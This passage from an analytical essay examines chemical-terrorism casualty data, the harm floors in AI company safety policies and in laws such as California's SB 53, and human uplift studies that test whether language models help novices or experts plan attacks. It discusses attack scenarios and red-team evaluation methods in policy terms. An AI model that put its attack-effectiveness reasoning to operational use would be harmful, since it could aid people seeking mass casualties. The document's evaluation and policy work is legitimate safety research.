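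Binder's total of at least 5,845 injuries is hardly more than the official count for Tokyo alone. The Tokyo count plus the hundreds injured in Taza would exceed that total, so the database must use a lower figure for Tokyo or have no figure for some other large attacks. Binder says the number of injured is unknown in 38 cases. Since the threshold for the top category is 100 casualties, missing counts like these could change whether an attack is included.

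It is also unclear which edition of the data Gupta and colleagues used. Their chemical, biological and radiological plots add up to 518, and they count 240 uses of these three kinds even after removing the vague plots. *Breaking taboos*, an article on insurgents' use of these weapons, reports that POICN held 517 cases of all kinds from 1990 to 2017, of which 224 were uses. A later edition could explain the difference, as could counting plots twice when they involved two kinds of agent. The main chemical result seems fairly robust, though. Binder's percentages imply about 456 chemical events, of which 237, or 52 percent, were attacks or attempts. This is close to the 55 percent that Gupta and colleagues found.

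### What each reading can claim

Attacks with 100 or more casualties are rare, even among groups that get as far as using a chemical, and people who trust the skill barrier can fairly cite this. But the database doesn't show that poor quality is the reason, because it includes assassins as well as would-be mass murderers. The 3 percent figure also doesn't give the chance that the next plot will cause mass casualties, because it is an average over very different plots, nearly all of them from before language models were widely available. Binder found no year after 2017 with more than ten recorded events of any type.

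The argument that crude agents are dangerous enough is the strongest, since it doesn't depend on what kept deaths down. But the attacks on Matsumoto, Tokyo and Taza can't be treated as typical. The base rates are also weak evidence that chemical weapons are more dangerous than biological ones in terrorists' hands. None of the 23 biological uses in the figures from Gupta and colleagues caused 100 or more casualties, but there would be about a 30 percent chance of that even if the true rate were 5 percent, the same as for chemicals.

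This evidence doesn't rule out an important role for quality, because failing to isolate an effect doesn't show that the effect is small. But the Ghouta death toll doesn't measure what Aum was missing, since the attacks differed in delivery, setting and medical care as well as in product. Those who worry most about improvement need separate evidence that a model would make a particular group more dangerous.

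An evaluator may still have to make an assumption about quality to estimate a risk. Breiger (2016), discussing the reliability of CBRN data, quotes a useful rule for such cases, which is that policymakers must be told if different assumptions about gaps in the data lead to different conclusions. Here that means giving them one estimate in which quality matters a great deal and another in which it hardly matters, and telling them that the historical record isn't enough to determine which is right.

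## What AI safety policies and laws count as serious chemical harm

An estimate of risk is of little use until someone decides how much harm is serious. AI companies can make that decision when they set a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A threshold for chemical weapons usually describes an attacker and the help a model would have to give. It may also include a harm floor, the minimum number of deaths, injuries or losses that counts.

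California's and New York's laws and OpenAI's policy count serious injuries as well as deaths, but don't define "serious injury". Most of the other main policies and laws give no number of casualties, and none counts deaths alone.

### What the companies have written

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

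The policy sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic". A footnote describes catastrophic risk as the most severe harm that advanced AI could do, with "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Read strictly, this description excludes every chemical attack a terrorist group has carried out. But CB-1 is about the harm a weapon could cause, rather than the harm it caused in a particular attack, and the Ghouta attack showed that sarin can kill more than a thousand people.

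The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. It assumes a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would have to replace the scarce specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists in the world. The resulting event would have to be at least as bad as COVID-19.

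OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have similar policies. The wording in the table comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, and the frameworks that Meta and Amazon published in February 2025. The dates matter because companies often revise these documents. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

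| Threshold | Attacker | Help from the model | Harm floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | people with a basic technical background | significant help with known weapons | "catastrophic damages", no number |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | a well-resourced team | replaces scarce experts on novel weapons | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | anyone with basic relevant training | meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | none in the threshold itself |
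| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level | people with low to medium resources | uplift in a set of reference scenarios | extra expected harm at "severe scale", no number |
| Meta, High and Critical | people with low or moderate skill | significant uplift (High) or making the attack possible (Critical) | a catastrophic outcome, no number |
| Amazon, critical threshold | someone who is not an expert in the subject | expert-level instruction, beyond what public tools offer | a usable weapon, no number |

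Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI defines the "severe harm" that the framework is meant to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The High level's own wording covers helping a novice make any known chemical threat, but an evaluator could use this definition to limit it to threats that could hurt thousands of people.

Meta's framework has a similar tension. It listed the spread of known "medium-impact" chemical and biological weapons among the outcomes to prevent, but it described catastrophic outcomes in general as large-scale and devastating. Sarin used on a subway seems to be a medium-impact weapon, but it is unclear whether such an attack would count as large-scale and devastating.

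### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute substantially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. For chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the model has to give expert-level help in creating or releasing the weapon, regardless of the attacker's own skill.

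SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish the capability thresholds they use and explain how they assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set a threshold itself. Anthropic addresses the legal definition in separate compliance documents rather than in its main policy. In a framework whose definitions resemble California's, Anthropic prioritizes biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. Chemical weapons are not on that list, although SB 53 names them.

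When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the act defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The state then amended the law to follow California's more closely, lowering the casualty threshold to California's figure of more than 50 people. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It sets no minimum number of casualties. Developers who sign it must assess the risk that a model enables chemical attacks, either by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or by significantly increasing the impact of an attack, and they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Under the AI Act, one death or one case of serious harm to someone's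 health is enough to make an incident reportable.

### Would the past attacks count?

The next table compares the harm floors with the amount of harm caused by the two Aum attacks and by the Islamic State's largest mustard attack, at Taza Khurmatu. No AI model helped with any of these attacks, and the table does not cover whether one could have.

| Harm floor | Tokyo | Matsumoto | Taza Khurmatu |
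|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and Amazon: no casualty number | yes | yes | yes |
| California, and New York as amended: more than 50 dead or seriously injured | depends on "serious injury" | depends on "serious injury" | records too poor to tell |
| New York as first passed: 100 or more | depends on "serious injury" | probably not | records too poor to tell |
| OpenAI's severe harm: thousands dead or gravely injured | no | no | almost certainly not |
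| Anthropic, CB-1: "catastrophic damages" | too vague, probably not | too vague, probably not | too vague, probably not |
| Google DeepMind and Meta: "severe" or "catastrophic" | too vague | too vague | too vague |
| Anthropic, CB-2: comparable to COVID-19 | no | no | no |

The attacks fall very close to California's threshold. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", and a court wouldn't have to adopt the meanings used in other California laws, which differ. In workplace safety law, an injury is generally serious if it puts someone in hospital for more than observation or tests. In criminal law, examples of serious bodily injury include losing consciousness and the prolonged impairment of an organ.

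Tokyo had 13 deaths, so it needs 38 serious injuries to pass 50. If a hospital stay is enough, one hospital settles the matter. St. Luke's admitted 106 people with mild to moderate poisoning, and three of its critical patients survived, so

13 + 106 + 3 = 122

which clears even New York's original floor. But most of these patients went home within a few days, and a lawyer could argue that many were only under observation.

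The count is lower if it includes only life-threatening injuries. St. Luke's had three critical survivors among 641 patients. At the same rate, the 5,800 people injured across the city would include about 27, and adding the dead gives about 40. The Tokyo attack would then fall short of the floor, but this estimate is rough, and an undercount of a dozen people would reverse the result.

In Matsumoto, hospitals admitted 58 people who recovered, and eight others died. The total of 66 is enough for California but not for New York's original text. Counting lasting illness instead of hospital admissions gives a similar result. By coincidence, 58 residents still had symptoms after one year, and 46 did after three, which makes 66 and 54 with the dead. On that reading, whether the attack counted would depend on a handful of people with tired eyes or blurred vision. If only critical cases count, the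 attack almost certainly doesn't qualify.

It also matters whether the law counts psychological injury. About 260 of the Tokyo survivors who attended check-ups had trauma scores high enough to suggest a stress disorder. If even a fifth of them really had one, and a court accepted it as a serious injury, the Tokyo attack would pass the threshold on those cases alone.

The reports on Taza lack medical information about how many people were seriously injured. Two children died, so the attack would need 49 serious injuries to meet the threshold, or about 6 percent of the 800 people in the lowest count. That percentage can vary widely, as reports from Marea, Syria, show. The hospital director there described a fifth of the August patients as severe, but found only two moderate cases among the 52 he knew of in September. Applied to Taza, the August rate would give 160 serious injuries, and the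 September rate would give about 31 if moderate cases count as serious.

The property-loss test is unlikely to change any of these answers. Nerve agents and mustard contaminate buildings but mostly don't destroy them, and there is no published account of property losses near $1 billion from any of the three attacks.

The "single incident" condition matters more, because it prevents attacks from being added together. The Islamic State's mustard attacks on five occasions might meet the threshold together, while most would fall short individually. The five trains in Tokyo presumably count as one incident, since the attackers struck them together as part of one plan.

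OpenAI's floor is far above all three attacks. Even if every moderate, severe and critical case in Tokyo counted as a grave injury, the total including deaths would be only about 1,050. Taza could reach the floor only if most of the thousands who sought treatment were gravely ill, which nobody claims. Ghouta probably would reach it. The floor is coherent, but it is a demanding standard for a policy about novices because only a state has ever reached it with a chemical weapon.

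Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists as rare, "with limited casualties", and argues that attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic level. Anthropic therefore seems to place the Tokyo attack below its floor. But the report also calls some historical chemical attacks "extremely damaging", without naming them, so the company may have a lower floor in mind than its footnote suggests.

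### Skilled groups with a known weapon

A group like Aum in early 1995 fits neither of Anthropic's thresholds well. Some of its scientists had more training than the people described in CB-1. It had the money and graduates described in CB-2, but sarin isn't a novel weapon, and Aum's attacks were far smaller in scale than COVID-19. A model that helped such a group improve its sarin could do real harm without clearly reaching either threshold.

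This gap looks deliberate. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report assumes that AI won't make much difference to well-resourced groups seeking known weapons, because they can already make them, according to the blogger thezvi (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). He disagrees because making the task much easier still matters. Aum's history partly supports him, since the group could make sarin but never made it well, though better advice might not have changed its leaders' priorities.

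Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, in March 2025, came closer to covering this case by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. A terrorist sect isn't a state programme, but the threshold was based on the idea that a model can help people who already have experts. The current policy covers expert teams only if their weapons are novel.

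California's law counts expert-level help no matter who receives it. The EU Code goes further by treating an increase in an attack's impact as a risk in its own right, which is very close to revisionist uplift, meaning help in improving an existing plan. Google DeepMind's wording can also cover this kind of help, because a model can add to expected harm by making an attack more harmful as well as by making it more likely. However, its threshold covers only people with low to medium resources.

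Lowering the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic wouldn't be enough to fix CB-1. Even if Anthropic counted 50 serious injuries as catastrophic, the threshold would still be about people with a basic background. California's law does cover help for experts, but it might not cover another attack like the one on the Tokyo subway if a court counted only life-threatening injuries.

### How developers have applied the thresholds

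Developers have declared thresholds reached as a precaution, mainly on evidence about biology. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High for biology and chemistry together. OpenAI turned on the safeguards although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

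Anthropic had taken a similar step two months earlier with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed stronger protection. Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reports that plans written with the model's help scored 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for plans written with only the internet. It applied the safeguards even though the ratio of 2.53 was below its own threshold of 2.8 and every plan contained a critical failure.

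In February, Anthropic (2026) explained its rewritten policy and admitted that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. In its biology example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high.

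The company had trouble in biology, and its conclusions about chemistry have weaker support. The February Risk Report has a table of evidence on the models' "chemical and biological weapons capabilities". The table covers the bioweapons trial, expert questioning about bioweapons, two sets of virology tests, and tests of skills such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences, but nothing about chemical weapons. The same report says that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, has high levels of chemistry knowledge, but a model can know a lot of chemistry without being useful to an attacker.

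By the spring, Anthropic had become more definite. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1 and that, according to the card, it could save even experts substantial time. Such savings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people who are already capable gain little.

The August Risk Report went a little further. According to a news report on it republished by Webull, Anthropic is "acting as though" its models have crossed the threshold for significant help with chemical or biological weapons. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also treats CB-1 as reached. These decisions to apply safeguards don't establish that a novice could use the model to make a nerve agent. Reaching a joint threshold for chemical and biological weapons also doesn't show that the model is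 dangerous in both fields.

Anthropic has not declared CB-2 reached, but it changed the threshold's wording in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the attackers in question and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August the company said that its models might give these attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the old one.

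Anthropic (2026) explained in the policy's update log that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". That may be right, since almost any competent assistant significantly helps with something. Still, thezvi worries that the new version covers only replacing experts and omits other routes to the same harm. He wants companies to honour a threshold even if they come to think it shouldn't count, because they are under pressure to release models and will find reasons to relax their rules. He isn't accusing them of ignoring risk, since he also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

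### The case for a high floor

The best argument for a high floor is that a pandemic could be so much worse than any chemical attack. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19. A model that raised the chance of one such pandemic by one in a million would add

0.000001 × 7,000,000 to 13,000,000 = 7 to 13

expected deaths, which is roughly the death toll in Tokyo. A company with a limited number of biosecurity and chemistry specialists might reasonably put nearly all of them to work on pandemics. thezvi agrees with that focus and calls a chemical attack "terrible but a much smaller threat".

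This is a good argument for spending more on biology, but it doesn't show that chemical attacks deserve no weight once that money has been spent. The calculation compares only deaths, so it leaves out nearly everyone the Tokyo attack hurt. Nobody knows whether a model raises the chance of a pandemic by one in a million or by a thousand times more or less than that. The terrorism data from Gupta and colleagues include 11 chemical attacks that caused 100 or more casualties, whereas no terrorist group is known to have started a pandemic.

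Anthropic adds that a chemical campaign would offer chances to catch the attackers before it became catastrophic. The police didn't stop Aum in the nine months or so between its Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks, but they raided its buildings within days of the second, and mass arrests followed. Aum never carried out a third attack on that scale. So the argument holds up fairly well if "catastrophic" means thousands of deaths, but if the Tokyo attack counts as catastrophic, the authorities had warning in time and failed to use it.

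A high threshold for serious harm also means that companies have to filter fewer kinds of questions, so they turn away fewer people by mistake. Chemistry students, farmers, doctors and factory safety staff all ask about toxic substances. As a hypothetical example, if 10 million people ask a model about chemistry and ten of them want to hurt someone, a filter that wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest turns away about 100,000 people.

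Companies can reduce this burden by exempting vetted users from the filters. Anthropic has allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 such exemptions. Exemptions help big firms more than students or small laboratories. The threshold's uplift requirement is a better answer, because it gives a company little reason to block a question that a search engine could answer, however low the floor is.

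### The case for a low floor

People who want a lower threshold can point to the table of past attacks. A chemical weapons policy with a threshold of thousands of grave injuries would exclude all the harm terrorists have done with these weapons so far. Most people would find it strange if the policy did not cover an AI-assisted repeat of the Tokyo attack, which killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospital.

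One reply is that thresholds are about future attacks, which AI could make worse than past ones. This is a fair reading of CB-1, because it refers to a weapon's potential. But an evaluator then has to judge how bad an attack could have been, and can't determine that from the historical record. Checking a model against a stated level of harm, such as 100 casualties, is much easier than checking it against an undefined catastrophe.

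A more serious objection is that a very low threshold would cover too much. Common criminals can injure 50 people with ordinary poisons or industrial chemicals. A company that treated all such cases as catastrophic would have less attention for the worst ones and might frustrate its users. SB 53 avoids some of this by requiring expert-level help and a weapon, so advice on mixing a cleaning product wouldn't qualify.

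A company could also set two floors for serious harm, with different safeguards for each, instead of choosing one. Help towards an attack on the scale of Tokyo might call for refusals and monitoring, while help towards a pandemic might also call for much stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy already works this way for biology, with tougher recommendations at CB-2 than at CB-1, but it lacks a low floor for chemical harm. Anthropic comes close to accepting the need for one when it writes that even a modest rise in the risk of a chemical or biological attack should be a high priority.

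The threshold for serious chemical harm may currently make little difference for the most capable models, because their biological risks have already triggered safeguards that are also meant to cover chemical weapons. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the safeguards do this. When Anthropic paid outside hackers to break its filters, all eight harmful questions it gave them were about biology.

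The harm threshold matters more for weaker models. In February 2026 Anthropic still kept several older or smaller models under lighter protections because it judged them less capable, and the evidence it published for that judgement was again biological. A model might be too weak to help much with a virus but still be useful to someone with a crude chemical weapon, and a company has no particular reason to check for this if its threshold is based on pandemics.

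## Whether uplift studies can detect improvement

Gupta and colleagues appear to have run the only large study that measures help in improving a chemical attack plan separately from help in writing one. They found some improvement in chemistry, but their rule for declaring a serious risk did not allow improvement to count by itself. Most other uplift studies don't measure improvement. They test, mostly in biology, whether a model gets beginners to a first success.

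### How the Amazon study worked

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 "red teams", people who play the attacker in an exercise. Each team seems to have been one person. The 137 in the chemistry part had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but none had finished a degree in it. All of them received the same scenario, in which a lone attacker with a budget of $7,500 aims to cause at least 100 casualties, and they wrote plans without making anything.

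| Group | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours | People in chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | wrote a plan using internet search | revised the same plan with the model | 45 |
| Control | wrote a plan using internet search | – | 47 |
| Treatment | wrote a plan with the model | – | 45 |

Gupta and colleagues measured generative uplift by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the plans written without the model on the first day. They measured revisionist uplift by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with the same people's original plans.

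Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan. The technical experts judged whether the science was correct and complete, while the operational experts judged the non-scientific parts, including whether the police would stop the plot. Both groups estimated the chance that the plan would deliver the agent and the chance that it would cause the intended casualties.

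The study counted uplift as "material" only if a score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale. The same score had to pass both tests twice, once for plans written from scratch and once for revised plans. No chemistry score met this standard. The revised plans got better operational scores, but there was no technical uplift of either kind.

Only the radiological plans met the rule. Amazon then retrained the model, updated its content filters and retested it. The paper reports that the new version stayed below the thresholds. For chemistry, Gupta and colleagues recommend finding out why the model improved plans without helping people create them. They give this a "low-medium" priority.

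### Eleven percent against two criteria

The study also assessed whether the plans made with the model were likely to work. It based its threshold on the historical rates for chemical plots, which have the limits described earlier, and used the lower of the two expert groups' average ratings.

| Chemistry plans made with the model | Technical experts | Operational experts | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
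| Chance of delivering the agent | 11% | 23% | 55% |
| Chance of at least 100 casualties | 11% | 19% | 3% |

The plans fell far short of the first criterion, 55 percent, and easily passed the second, 3 percent. Neither result is very informative about improvement, because the historical plots behind both criteria include simple poisonings by people who never wanted to hurt 100 people. That makes 55 percent a strange standard for these plans and 3 percent a low one.

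The technical experts also gave plans the same 11 percent chance of delivering the agent and of causing 100 casualties, which implies that nearly every successful delivery would cause 100 casualties. Historically, about one use in 20 did. The comparison is rough because the ratings are averages of separate estimates, and the scenario called for an attack on a crowd. But the experts may have overestimated the harm, in which case passing the 3 percent criterion is less alarming than it sounds.

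More importantly, this part of the study has no control group. It compares plans made with the model to history, and plans made without the model might have received the same 11 percent. The test can therefore show that a plan looks dangerous, but it can't show that the model made the plan more dangerous.

### Why improvement alone could not count

Under the study's rule, a model that helped people repair flawed plans but not write new ones from scratch would count as providing no material uplift, however large the improvement. Gupta and colleagues argue that requiring both kinds of improvement gives more confidence that an effect is real. This is reasonable, since a study with dozens of comparisons will produce some positive results by chance.

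A second result can confirm the first only if both measure the same thing. Gupta and colleagues write that the two kinds of uplift capture "fundamentally different phenomena". If so, the absence of one is little reason to doubt the other. Repeating the revision part with new participants would be a better check.

The minimum effect size is also a problem. It is a tenth of the scale, or ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, so a model that doubled the chance of mass casualties from 3 to 6 percent would fall well short. Even without the requirement for both kinds of uplift, the rule would therefore be insensitive to improvement when the starting risk is low.

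The study may also overstate the model's contribution. The crossover group had four extra hours to revise its plans, and some of its operational improvement may have come from a night's sleep and another look at the document. No group revised with internet search alone, so the study can't separate these effects from the model's.

This flaw makes the lack of technical uplift somewhat more convincing, since even extra time and a model together didn't produce any. But the crossover group was small, with 45 people. For a single score, a before-and-after comparison needs about 34 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate change (half a standard deviation). Researchers who test many scores need stronger evidence for each, so with a hypothetical 20 scores they would need roughly 60 people.

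### Leaving out people with training

The study's upper limit on education would have excluded many of the people behind the recorded casualties, such as Aum's scientists and the Islamic State's engineer Abu Malik. Gupta and colleagues worried that such people's existing skill would inflate the result, and they wanted the study to match safety policies that focus on newly enabled attackers.

An earlier trial suggests that the worry about existing skill is manageable, because the experts' knowledge did not produce a false alarm. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 biology students, with a control group. The trial found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, according to the review of past work by Gupta and colleagues.

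The policy reason is sounder, and the study was a fair way to test a model against Amazon's own threshold for non-experts. But the result can't be generalized to a group like Aum, even though trained groups such as Aum helped set the historical criteria. The study therefore measured beginners against a record that was partly the work of chemists.

Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier human studies. None fully distinguished between help starting from scratch and help with improvement, and all but one were mainly about biology.

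### A better plan is not a better product

The technical graders rated the model's instruction at expert level or above in 69 percent of the chemistry cases, but they gave the resulting plans an average 11 percent chance of delivering the agent. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the graders' estimates are projections, because nobody carried out the plans.

The exercise also differs from real improvement because a group that already has a crude weapon has seen its own work go wrong, whereas a participant on the second day had only a document written the day before. The study calls this revisionist uplift, but it is closer to editing. A real group might get more from a model because it could ask about actual problems, or less because advice that reads well may be useless in practice. Biologists have at least tried to measure how well a model's advice works in a laboratory.

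### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of summer 2025 with safety filters off.

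The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. But so few people succeeded that the margin of error runs from models cutting the success rate to a quarter to models multiplying it by 2.6. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

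The more detailed results differ from the main result. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models succeeded than of the group without. In the task of growing human cells, the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. A statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the typical benefit at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

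Whether a study can detect improvement depends more on how it is scored than on the size of the benefit. Pass-or-fail scoring can't show that a participant failed at step nine instead of step four, or that someone who would have passed anyway did the job better. The second case is the one that matters for a group with a crude weapon.

The trial gives little direct evidence about such groups, since it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may have struggled because they could not recognise wrong answers or think of good follow-up questions. Trained people can do both. This explanation fits the view that models help skilled people more, but it is a guess, and the trial had no skilled people to test it on. Participants with a little more experience of biology didn't benefit noticeably more than the others.

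### Paper tests and later evidence

Computer-based tests of beginners show much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. The one exception was a virology test with long-form answers, where people with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference too small to matter.

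A large gain in on-screen tasks can therefore coincide with no detectable gain in finished laboratory work. Because the tasks and the people were different, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the laboratory itself. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat better plans as evidence of better weapons.

A lack of hands-on skill, which text can't teach, and incorrect advice from the models both seem to have held back participants in the laboratory trial. Participants in both halves of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which is consistent with a lack of hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a later analysis of the participants' chats, reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. It also reports that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

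If bad advice held participants back, the trial is less reassuring about current models than about those of 2025. People given more accurate advice might still fail in the lab, and only another trial could show whether they would. Nobody seems to have published one with 2026 models.

There is less evidence about trained people. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This is weak evidence against the fear that skilled groups would gain most, at least for hands-on work. But the report describes ordinary science rather than a controlled trial, and a small benefit to a university chemist may be a poor guide to how much AI would help someone stuck on a particular problem.

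### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial shows how much the findings depend on what researchers count. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT.

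| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If ChatGPT had made no difference, its group would still have had at least three of the four successes in the first row about one time in four. The gap narrowed on a second attempt. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, so the trial doesn't show what either group could have done without that help.

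The last row is the most relevant to chemical weapons. In each group, one person finished every step but had no confirmed product. Both would have counted as successes in a study that scored only the procedure.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend scoring each stage separately and recording the mistakes people make. For some kinds of attacker, they also suggest measuring how much of a harmless substitute people produce. These methods would suit a study of improvement very well. The team also recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because such tasks make a first success easy to spot. Those tasks would not suit a study of improvement, which needs people who can already complete a task but do it badly.

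### Can biology stand in for chemistry?

Neither trial shows whether a model would help someone with a chemical weapon. Danzig thought that trained chemists could get further by following written procedures than biologists could. If he was right, biology trials would understate the risk from chemical weapons. But both trials supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist group would have to find for itself. Results from beginners in biology may also not apply to chemists of any kind. The trials could therefore understate or overstate the risk, and there is no good basis for saying which error is larger.

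No comparable laboratory trial in chemistry seems to exist, perhaps partly because of safety. Romero-Severson and colleagues insist that no likely mistake should create a hazard, which is probably harder to guarantee when beginners mix chemicals. Trained chemists working on a harmless substitute would be safer and more relevant participants.

People in the field know about the gap. In a set of lessons published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, a senior author on the large biology trial writes that the trial directly addressed only one threat, beginners who could not otherwise do the work. He expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define, and he wants researchers to start piloting them now. His example, however, is experts designing something new. A group with a known weapon that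 works poorly falls between these two cases and might be easier to study, since researchers already know what a good result looks like.

### A hypothetical hundred plots

A simple calculation shows what a study loses by counting only first attempts. The historical rates come from the database figures given earlier, and everything else is hypothetical. Let P be the number of chemical plots, u the share that lead to a use, and s the share of uses that cause at least 100 casualties. The expected number of large attacks is then

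P × u × s

For 100 plots at the historical rates, this gives

100 × 214/387 × 11/214 ≈ 2.8

or about 3. Now suppose that AI either inspires 20 more plots of the same average quality or doubles the share of uses that become large attacks.

| Hypothetical case | Plots | Uses that become large | Large attacks | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | 100 | 5% | 2.8 | – |
| Twenty more plots | 120 | 5% | 3.4 | 0.6 |
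| Double the share | 100 | 10% | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Both | 120 | 10% | 6.8 | 4.0 |

An assessment that counted only new plots would include the 0.6 and leave out the 2.8. But the table compares a 20 percent increase in plots with a 100 percent increase in the share, so it doesn't show that improvement is the greater danger. Equal percentage increases in either number have the same effect, so 100 extra plots would do as much harm as doubling the share.

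The assumption that every plot benefits is also generous. If a model could double the share for only one plot in ten, it would add about 0.3 large attacks, fewer than the 20 new plots would add. But the new plots may do worse than the historical ones, which include those of Aum and the Islamic State. If beginners did half as well, their 20 plots would also add about 0.3.

The calculation also counts all large attacks equally, whether they injure exactly 100 people or as many as the Tokyo attack did. If a model helped attackers cause harm on the scale of Tokyo instead of injuring 100 people, the figures in the table would not change.

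Detecting a doubling like this one would be hard even in a safe setting. If 5 percent of people completed a harmless laboratory task without a model and 10 percent completed it with one, researchers would need about 430 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of finding the difference. Hong and colleagues had about 76 per group. Studies that measure how well people do, rather than whether they pass, would usually need far fewer participants.

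### Counting first attempts by beginners

The simplest rule would treat a model as dangerous when it lets beginners do something they could not do before. Most company policies use roughly this rule. It covers by far the largest number of people, beginners are easy to recruit, and the outcome is clear. It also doesn't restrict a model only because it saves a chemist a few hours.

Even this rule is expensive to apply properly. According to METR, the large biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. One proposal is to run such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release.

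The main objection to the rule is that it deliberately leaves out improvement. It may also be triggered late, because a model that can help a beginner complete an entire project has probably been solving parts of it for trained people for some time. Both drawbacks are acceptable if hardly any groups have a crude weapon, but the trials provide no evidence that this is the case.

### Counting improvement for people already trying

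An evaluator could instead ask whether a model materially improves the work of people who can already do a task. Trained chemists would attempt two similar harmless tasks, one with the model and one without. Comparing each chemist's two results would make differences in skill matter much less. Half of the chemists would use the model first, which would separate the model's effect from the effect of task order. The two effects were mixed together in the Amazon study.

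Besides the difficulty of finding the chemists, a rule that counted every improvement could cover almost any competent assistant, as the old wording of Anthropic's CB-2 could. Companies might respond with filters that block ordinary chemists along with the few who mean harm.

A minimum effect size would help, but somebody has to choose it. Under this rule, the operational gain in chemistry that Gupta and colleagues found, which they describe as approaching the material threshold, might have been enough to trigger safeguards. But the study had no group that revised its plans using only the internet, so a company would have been acting on a gain that might have come from extra time. Researchers need to run better studies before the rule can do much good.

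Improvement on a harmless task also may not carry over to a weapon. Every safe experiment has this limitation, including those with beginners, which is a reason to treat the result as a warning rather than a measurement of risk.

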